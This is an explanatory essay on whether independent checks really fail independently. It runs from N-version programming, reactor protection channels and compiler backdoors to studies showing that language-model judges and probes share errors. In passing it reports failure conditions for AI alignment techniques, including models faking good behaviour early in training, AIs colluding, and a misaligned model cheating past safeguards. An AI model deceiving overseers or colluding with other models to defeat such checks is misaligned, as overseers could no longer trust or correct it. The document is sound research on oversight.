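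In 1939 Turing studied what happens when one repeatedly extends a system by adding the statement that it is consistent as a new axiom. Each new system can prove that the old one is consistent. But it contains all the old axioms, so if the old system is inconsistent, the new one is too and will still prove the old one consistent. Moving to the new system therefore doesn't help someone who seriously doubts the old one. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that arithmetic is consistent is better evidence, because it uses only a weak part of arithmetic and one principle of induction that arithmetic cannot prove. Someone who finds that principle more certain than arithmetic as a whole can learn something from the proof.

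## Independent checks in safety engineering

Engineers who design aircraft and reactors need systems that fail less often than any single part they can make. For hardware, they often install spares. If a machine has three identical pumps, they will probably wear out at different times, so two can keep running while someone repairs the third. Spare copies of a program do not help in the same way, because software does not wear out. It fails because of design mistakes, which are the same in every copy.

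In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed a remedy, N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The finished programs all run on every input, and a voter passes on the answer that most of them give. The founding conjecture is that teams who work independently will seldom make mistakes that cause similar errors on the same input. Suppose that three programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is

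3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 0.001² = 3 in a million

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers were already relying on this assumption in pairs of programs that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. Some people wanted to test such pairs by checking only whether their outputs agreed, and someone even suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

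Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that takes simulated radar readings, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the matching output of a carefully tested reference program.

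Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average was about 700 failures per million. If failures were independent, these individual failure rates would lead two or more programs to fail together on about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence.

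Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which another research group had already tried out. The common faults they had analyzed all appeared in programs from both universities, so having programmers work at different places did not prevent them.

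Avizienis and several former students criticized the experiment, calling the programming process casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study at UCLA, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In 1990 Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, but a voter can be defeated by simultaneous failures, and two programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms so that the voter could compare intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ.

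The reply's best evidence is a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The experiment used a development method close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was on its team. Its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently.

The founding conjecture survived in a sense, because it predicted only a "low probability" of similar errors, without giving a number. Voting also reduced failures considerably. In their reply, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate for groups of three programs at 40 per million, compared with 700 for single programs. If the same programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

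Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 programs in three programming languages that passed 200 tests. They then ran the programs on a million inputs. If failures had been independent, several programs would have failed together in about 115 cases, but this happened in 429. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. The two circles differ if the points form a long, flat triangle.

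Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, but much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can make correlated errors. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a specification that fail on input x. If an engineer picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

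P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance, which measures how much θ differs from input to input. The term (E[θ])² is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, so on average two programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two inputs occur equally often, an easy one on which 1% of programs fail and a hard one on which 19% fail. A random program therefore fails 10% of the time. If failures were independent, two random programs would fail together 1% of the time, but they actually do so 1.81% of the time, the average of 0.01² and 0.19². If the first program fails, the input was probably the hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 10% to about 18%.

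The variance has the same role here as the correlation term in the formula for false agreement between two judges. Keeping programmers apart prevents them from copying one another's mistakes, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the task makes likely.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the size of this effect for an invented but plausible population of programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000 on average. An engineer who assumed independence would expect a majority vote among five programs to have a failure rate below one in a billion, but reaching that rate would take 17. On the hardest inputs, voting can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, the majority of three programs fails on it about 65% of the time, and adding more programs pushes that figure toward 100%.

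### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if teams deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs. The formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, but unlike a variance it can be negative. In the example above, suppose method B reverses the difficulties, so that 19% of its programs fail on the first input and 1% on the second. Each method still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that both fail on either input is 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%, which is less than a fifth of the 1% expected if they failed independently.

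Engineers can therefore hope for better than independence, but methods with opposite weaknesses are hard to find. Using different programming languages may not be enough. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of the 146 pairs where both programs sometimes failed, both failed on exactly the same inputs. Nuclear engineers take a more promising approach by building separate protection channels that respond to different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. A fault in one measurement need not affect the other, although only a test can show how often the two channels fail together.

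### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to avoid estimating the covariance. Their work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly call it free of faults. Its designers had to show only that it would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The other channel is hard-wired and does much less, so one might reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

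Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof starts from the fact that a perfect channel never fails, so the whole system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next. Someone who already knows p_A learns nothing more from this about whether the complex channel will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and p_B at 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

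This is why simplicity can replace diversity. Engineers have to show that the simple channel probably has no faults, which is realistic only if it does very little. They do not have to show that the two channels fail on different demands or that different people designed them, because the proof already allows for the greatest possible overlap between the channels' failures.

The values of p_A and p_B are themselves uncertain, and one cause could defeat both channels. For example, both might read the same broken sensor, or the designers might have misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for such common causes:

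P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' own estimates. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which would double the bound in the example. Improving either channel could then at most halve the bound.

P_B is the weak point because the probability that a design is perfect is a judgement, whereas assessors can estimate the complex channel's failure rate by testing it on thousands of realistic demands. They can support the judgement with proofs and clean test results, but a single failure would show that the design is not perfect.

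### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Proof checkers apply the same idea in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a relatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or on how the author found it.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which computer scientists had based many other results. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked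 Lean proof.

A proof kernel is a good counterexample to the strict version of the claim, which forbids a verifier to share its input with the system. The kernel reads only a file the prover supplies, and the prover can run the kernel itself. The check is still very useful because the kernel doesn't accept a step just because it is plausible. A second language model reading an informal proof might well miss the same gap as the first. The kernel is not a counterexample to the weaker anchor version, because the rules of logic come from outside the prover.

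The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. A theorem about running time depends on definitions of an algorithm and of a single step. If the definitions let an algorithm look up any answer in an unlimited table in one step, 3-SAT would be easy by definition, and a faultless Lean proof would establish nothing of interest. Somebody has to read the definitions, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis there is further evidence, because other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a slip in OpenAI's formal definitions would be unlikely to carry over to those.

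For the same reason, Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from a valid proof of correctness. A program can fully satisfy a flawed specification. Proofs about software also depend on the tools and hardware used to build and run it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites seL4, an operating system core with a proof that it meets its specification. The seL4 team states that the proof relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code.

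### The compiler that hides its own alteration

A compiler translates source code written by people into machine code that a computer can run. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to alter a compiler so that checking its source code would not reveal the alteration. Many compilers translate their own source code, so an older version produces each new one. When Thompson's altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it translated clean source code for the compiler, it put both alterations into the new version.

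After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could delete the alterations from it. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, and anyone who recompiled it to be safe would get another altered compiler. This is an extreme case of coupling, because the suspect compiler produces its own replacement.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) offers a check that uses a second compiler:

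1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 will differ from the suspect because the two compilers produce different machine code. But it should behave as the source specifies, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an unaltered copy of the suspect would produce from that source. If the suspect was also made by compiling this source with itself, the step 2 output should be identical to the suspect, and a hidden alteration would show up as a difference. The method requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input.

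The second compiler can be slow and have many faults of its own, as long as it translates this one source correctly and doesn't add the same alteration. This is what the error version requires, and Wheeler's method shows how little that can be. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source for alterations visible there.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

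Most organisations cannot prove their systems correct, so they rely on rules about who does the checking. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, distinguishes three kinds of independence. Verifiers have technical independence if they did not develop the system and they form their own understanding of the problem, using their own tools where possible. They have managerial independence if a separate organisation decides what they examine and how. They have financial independence if the developers do not control their budget.

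Managerial and financial independence protect verifiers from pressure. A developer who controls the budget can cut short an inconvenient test, and a developer who manages the verifiers can steer them away from a weak component. But an honest and well-funded verifier can still misread the specification in the same way the developer did.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that shared AI models widen this gap. Two firms with no staff, managers or money in common can license the same model, one to write code and the other to check it. According to the paper, they would satisfy the standard and still have the same blind spots. A shared model arguably already violates technical independence, but an organisation chart wouldn't show that the firms share one.

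SPARTA's *SA-11(3)*, a security requirement with guidance for space missions, calls for an independent agent to verify the developer's test plans and evidence, but lets each organisation set its own criteria for independence. The agent must still receive enough information for the verification or have the authority to obtain it.

The distinction matters for the outside auditors that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the US government to hire by December 31, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). An outside auditor has its own managers, although a company that hires and pays its auditor has some financial influence over it. Being outside does not make the auditor technically independent. If it reads only the test results that the company supplies, it shares the company's input, and if it searches the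 company's records with the company's own model, it relies on a tool with the same origin as the system. An internal team with the raw logs and different tools might do a better technical check, but its managers could suppress what it found.

### Measuring how often builder and verifier fail together

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that organisations measure independence instead of inferring it from company names. Its measure, the coincident-failure ratio, applies to one builder and one verifier:

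ratio = P(flawed and passed) / (P(flawed) × P(missed))

P(flawed) is the share of the builder's outputs that contain a flaw, and P(flawed and passed) is the share that contain a flaw and that the verifier passes. P(missed) is the share of flaws the verifier misses when they come from a source other than the builder, such as testers who plant them. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio above 1 indicates shared failures. A ratio below 1 indicates that the verifier does better than it would under independence, a case Littlewood and Miller described.

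Suppose that an AI builder writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them flawed, and that an AI verifier misses 20% of planted flaws. If their failures are independent, we should expect 20 flawed programs to get through. If 60 get through, the ratio is 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 3, which means the verifier is three times as likely to miss the builder's flaws as planted ones.

The paper recommends a separate ratio for each type of flaw, because a verifier may catch the builder's memory errors but miss its mistakes about who has permission to do what. Organisations would have to measure the ratios again whenever either model changed. The paper also predicts that human reviewers will have a higher ratio if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own. This would be easy to test and, if true, easy to fix.

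A ratio of 3 would not prove that a common origin is to blame, because the builder's flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones, even for an unrelated verifier. Testers could find out by giving the same flaws to several verifiers, only some of which share the builder's origin. The ratio also doesn't measure a verifier's quality. A verifier that misses 90% of all flaws has a perfect ratio of 1, while one that misses 1% of planted flaws and 3% of the builder's has a ratio of 3 and is far more useful. The paper proposes the ratio but reports no measurements of its own.

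### Failures that alignment techniques share

AI developers often say they will combine several imperfect safeguards, a strategy that safety engineers call defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out how much the benefit of this strategy depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail at once with probability 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always fail together.

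Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. The first four are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, debate, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The fifth is representation engineering, which involves finding and changing the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The sixth is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. The seventh is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result.

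They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. Developers may reject a technique because it costs too much. AI abilities may become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. Models may learn early in training to fake good behavior. Several AIs may collude. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave in general (emergent misalignment). Checking an answer may be no easier than producing it. Good behavior in training may not carry over to new situations.

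| Technique | High cost | Extreme ability or jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI ratings | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
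| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means the technique may fail under that condition. Human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to almost the same conditions, so combining them adds little protection against those conditions. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only condition that clearly threatens both is poor carry-over from training. That condition threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

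These entries are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their text sometimes disagrees with their table. For example, they write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a problem for that technique. A shared "yes" shows only that two techniques could fail under the same condition, not how often they would. But even a rough table is more informative than a count of safeguards.

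### An adversary who looks for coincidences

A reader of Foom, an online magazine, made a more basic objection in a comment on its article about the paper. An intelligent adversary can make safeguards fail at the same time even if their failures would normally be unrelated, so the reader thinks that studying correlations is pointless. The article's author accepted the criticism. A burglar, for example, can cut the alarm wire and distract the guard dog with food on the same night, even if the two would rarely fail together by chance.

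The objection is sound as a criticism of the probabilities. Eckhardt and Lee's model averages over the inputs that occur in ordinary use, but an adversary can choose the inputs. If two safeguards both fail on the same one input in a billion, that input will rarely occur by chance, but an adversary who finds it can use it every time.

How much this matters depends on whether the AI system is itself an adversary. In a 2026 post on The Foretellix CTO Blog, a verification engineer compares defending against an advanced, already misaligned model to computer security, because the model may cheat to reach its goals. He compares testing and improving a mostly aligned model to ordinary safety work, where systematic testing does well. Measured correlations are useful in the second case, although people outside the company may still attack the safeguards.

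Whether safeguards share weaknesses matters even against an adversary. To defeat all the safeguards, an attacker must find an input on which they all fail or a way to disable them one by one, and both are harder to find when the safeguards have different weaknesses. Littlewood and Rushby's simple channel is useful here because, if it is perfect, it has no failing input to find. An attacker who knows how to make the complex channel fail raises p_A to 1, so the bound p_A × p_B becomes p_B. In the Sizewell-style example, the bound on the probability of failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and the remaining protection comes entirely from the chance that the simple channel has no faults.

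## How often language models make the same mistakes

Since 2025, several research groups have tested language models much as Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs, by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they got the same ones wrong. The models share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent, but knowing who developed them doesn't help much in predicting which models share errors.

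Counting how often two models agree is not enough. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, while two models that are right half the time will do so on only 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond the level that accuracy explains:

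similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure is zero for models that agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and negative for models that agree less often. Older measures of this kind counted any two wrong answers as agreement, but Goel and colleagues do so only when the wrong answers are the same. They also use the probability each model gives to every option, so observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

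For example, suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the right option an average probability of 80%. If the models were independent, they would agree on the right option 64% of the time and on a wrong one 0.2² / 3, or about 1.3%, of the time, for a total of about 65.3%. If they actually agree 74% of the time, their similarity is (0.74 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.25.

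### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. Each question had three wrong options, so models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Random choice among the wrong options would give 13% agreement there, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time.

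Random choice is a low bar, because people who write exams try to make the wrong options tempting. Two students who had never met would also agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. The differences between pairs of models are more informative, and Kim and colleagues estimated how they depend on the models' developers, architecture and accuracy:

| Change in agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
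|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

Shared origin matters, but accuracy matters much more on Helm. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, models from the same company did not have significantly more similar errors than models from different companies.

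Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An overseer who paired them because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

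### More accurate models, more similar errors

Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. If the trend continues, people will find it harder to spot a stronger model's mistakes, and other models will also be more likely to miss them.

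Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, two models both give the true answer to those, and their errors on the other questions are independent. If each model scores 60%, they will give the same answer on about 45% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. If each scores 90%, they will agree on about 90% of such questions, because the key is wrong on most of them. The similarity measure would also rise, from 0.06 to 0.29, although the models' real errors are unrelated in both cases.

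Goel and colleagues looked for other explanations of the trend. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the difficulty of the questions that strong models still get wrong explains little of it. The trend was stronger among models with extra training in following instructions. The results also suggested that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to make errors more diverse. All the models in both studies predate mid-2025, so the size of these effects may be different now.

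### Biased judges and useful teachers

A model is a biased judge of models that make the same errors. Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions in their own words, and nine open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters marked the answers right or wrong without a key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. This was partly because similar models also tended to be more accurate, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% to Llama's 51%.

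A judge can overrate related models without recognizing them or preferring their style. Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that marks answers correct only when they match its own. Such a judge accepts any error it would also make, so it overrates most weaker models, especially its relatives. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own are wrong. Having a close relative grade a model, instead of the model itself, therefore solves only part of the problem.

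Different errors can also be an advantage in training. Goel and colleagues tried weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model teaches a stronger one, with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The teachers had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. The teachers, which had already been trained on the tasks, scored 79.2%. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' score.

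Students gained more on tasks where their errors had been less like the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Goel and colleagues also trained a second version of each student on the true answers, to see what it could do with perfect teaching. On questions that this second version got wrong but the weak teacher got right, the student taught by the weak teacher was right 42% of the time. They conclude that the teacher passed on knowledge the student lacked. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since two training runs of one model rarely miss exactly the same questions.

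All of these results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias or limits the learning, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues consider an open problem.

### Nine judges on disputed questions

The nine judges in the panel described earlier, which was worth about 2.18 independent votes, came from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

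The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

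Choosing judges from different families did little to make their errors less alike. The correlation between errors was 0.44 for the two OpenAI models and for the two Meta models, and averaged 0.39 for models from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors all combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When the panel kept only the best judge from each family, its effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

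The weak point of this study is its human labels. Suppose 40 people say that the first sentence implies the second, 25 say that it contradicts it and 35 say neither. If all nine judges choose "neither", their answers count as nine shared errors, although 35 of the 100 people agree with them. Many of the 51 items were like this. Thirty-six of the 51 came from the most disputed third of the sample and only five from the least disputed third. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label, and on average 35% had chosen the panel's answer.

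The study tried to control for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them and simulating independent judges within each group. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. But this adjustment can't remove the effect of arbitrary labels. On two equally disputed items, the judges may all give the answer a narrow majority of people chose on one and the answer a narrow minority chose on the other. They will then be scored as right together on the first and wrong together on the second, and the simulation will count this as shared error.

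Disputed labels probably explain many of the 51 unanimous failures, but much less of the correlation between the judges. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.30. The judges also took RewardBench, a test where they pick the better of two replies and the correct choice doesn't depend on a vote among a hundred people. The panel was right on 92.7% of those items, yet it was worth only 1.99 independent votes. Some of that overlap may come from a bias toward the first reply, which all nine judges showed.

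The study also estimated that ten human labels on the same items were worth 5.8 votes. This comparison favors people because the study drew the labels at random from the same pool that supplied the answer key. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, the key records their misreading as the correct answer.

### What a different family buys

Gorbett and colleagues measured how strongly the models' errors correlate, as well as false agreement, the share of false claims that both judges accept. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, and five datasets of claims about numbers, common misconceptions, short passages and film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

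Most of the judges were probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a text. A mass-mean probe compares a claim's activations with the average activations for true claims and for false claims. A logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

| | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same family | 0.36 | 0.42 |
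| Error correlation, different families | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, same family | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| False agreement, different families | 8.9% | 8.9% |

With both kinds of probe, pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated. But it reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point with mass-mean probes, and slightly increased it with logistic probes.

Part of the reason is that two families contained only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs and were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues dropped those two models, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, the improvement stayed at about one point but was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

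Using a checker from a different model family does little to reduce false agreement, mainly because correlation accounts for only about half of it. The rest is chance overlap, which a change of family does not reduce. Family also matters little compared with the differences between individual pairs, whose false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An overseer would do much better to measure candidate pairs than to choose by family.

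Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated job market where firms used language models to rank applicants. The firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used an AI company's latest model. Those models made more similar errors than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, probes would share fewer errors than the models' answers do. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing mass-mean probes with the models' yes-or-no answers. The models answered yes too often, so the researchers first adjusted the answers until both methods accepted the same share of claims. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes.

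The improvement came almost entirely from higher accuracy. The overlap expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. The comparison also favors the probes, because the researchers trained them, but not the models, on labelled claims.

On average, a second probe disagreed with the better probe on only 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors, so it still missed most of them. The consistency floor, which counts contradictions that both judges accept, certified between 5% and 77% of the probes' false agreement, depending on the dataset and the kind of probe, and between 30% and 78% for the adjusted answers.

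Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both probes had accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on datasets it had trained on but only about 0.65 on new ones (guessing would give 0.5). A detector that used only one model's activations did as well as one that used both models'. A more accurate probe again helped more than a second model. Logistic probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones were the best at finding the errors of the weaker mass-mean probes, with an AUC of 0.90.

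### Disagreement as a sign of error

An earlier study by two of the same researchers looks more favorable to diversity. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then had a second model read the question and answer once, without generating any text. If the second model assigned the answer's tokens a low probability, the answer counted as suspicious.

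They tested seven models with between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the second model's surprise identified wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the first model's entropy, the signal Mason and Anand had proposed for finding fabrications.

Gorbett and Jana found that a verifier's advantage in accuracy had no clear relation to how well its surprise worked on MMLU. Models of the same size from different families did about as well as much stronger verifiers, and the researchers concluded that diversity was enough for this kind of task. Their individual results support a more limited conclusion:

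| Model that answers | Verifier | Accuracy of each | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same size, different family** | | | |
| OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 56%, 72% | 0.90 |
| OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | 56%, 62% | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | 56%, 62% | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | 56%, 72% | 0.71 |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 62%, 72% | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | OLMo 7B | 56%, 56% | 0.58 |
| **Larger verifier, same family** | | | |
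| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 7B | 42%, 72% | 0.84 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 43%, 62% | 0.82 |

Of the six verifiers that were the same size as the model they checked, five were more accurate than that model, by 5 to 16 points. In the one pair with equal accuracy, the AUC fell to 0.58, not far above guessing. Both verifiers from the same family as the model they checked did well. The study had no pairs that matched in both size and family, so it cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of accuracy.

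On TriviaQA, where models write out answers to trivia questions, stronger verifiers were clearly better. Pairs with a large accuracy gap had an average AUC of 0.78, against 0.59 for pairs with a small one. A verifier that lacks a fact cannot detect a wrong version of it, and models of similar size may lack many of the same facts. On school mathematics problems, there was no clear trend. Having the verifier solve each problem itself and compare the two answers raised the AUC there from 0.62 to 0.90, but took more computing.

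These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose two models each get 30% of true-or-false questions wrong, and their errors have the same correlation as those of the nine judges, 0.39. They are then wrong together on about 17% of the questions:

| | Correlated errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which they disagree | 26% | 42% |
| Chance that the first model is wrong if they disagree | 50% | 50% |
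| Chance that the first model is wrong if they agree | 23% | 16% |

When two models' errors are correlated, the models disagree less often, but each disagreement is just as good a reason to look again. Correlation does make their agreement weaker evidence, lowering the chance of an error only from 30% to 23%. Disagreement between two models can therefore be a useful warning, as Gorbett and Jana show, even if agreement between the same two models is weak reassurance, as the other studies show.

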